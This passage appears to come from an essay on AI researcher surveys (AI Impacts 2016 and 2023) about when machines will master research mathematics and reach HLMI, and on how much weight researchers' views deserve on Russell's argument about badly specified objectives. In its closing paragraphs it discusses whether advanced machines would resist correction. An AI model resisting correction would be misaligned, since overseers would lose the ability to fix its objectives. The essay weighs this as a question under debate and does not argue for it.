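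Respondents expected machines to take much longer to master research mathematics. In 2016 AI Impacts asked when machines would routinely and autonomously devise and prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. The median respondent gave this even odds of happening within 50 years. Respondents who gave probabilities instead of a number of years put the chance within ten years at 5%. In 2023 the combined forecast for the same task was 22 years, and respondents expected machines to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. A machine capable enough for Russell's argument to apply would have seemed decades away to someone with those expectations.

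### Judging an argument and judging a date

A researcher can be bad at predicting when HLMI will arrive and still be good at judging Russell's argument. The arrival date depends on money, hardware, politics and discoveries that nobody has made yet. The argument concerns what happens when a system optimises an objective that leaves something out, and machine-learning researchers choose objectives and watch systems optimise them as part of their work. Russell's own example of a failed prediction illustrates the difference. Rutherford was wrong about atomic power, but few people would have been better qualified to check the idea of a chain reaction if Szilard had shown it to him beforehand.

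The case against treating researchers as experts on the argument is that it contains predictions. Russell wrote about "highly advanced" machines, and respondents had to imagine how such machines would behave. Respondents in 2016 had only a rough idea of which narrow tasks machines would manage first, so they may also have had a poor idea of how far more capable machines would behave. The common objections in Gates's interviews, that developers will fix the problem as they go or that testing will catch it, are also forecasts about technology and institutions, and researchers have no better record with such forecasts than with predicting dates.

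Researchers' opinions deserve considerable weight on whether badly specified objectives cause trouble, because researchers have seen it happen. Their opinions deserve less weight on whether advanced machines would resist correction, which few respondents had any experience of, and on whether companies would notice the problem in time.

The answers about the value of working on the problem "today" deserve the least weight because they depend most directly on timing. A researcher who thought in 2016 that HLMI was 45 years away could reasonably have decided that the work should wait. If AI is advancing faster than that researcher expected, the reason to wait is weaker, but the problem is no less important.
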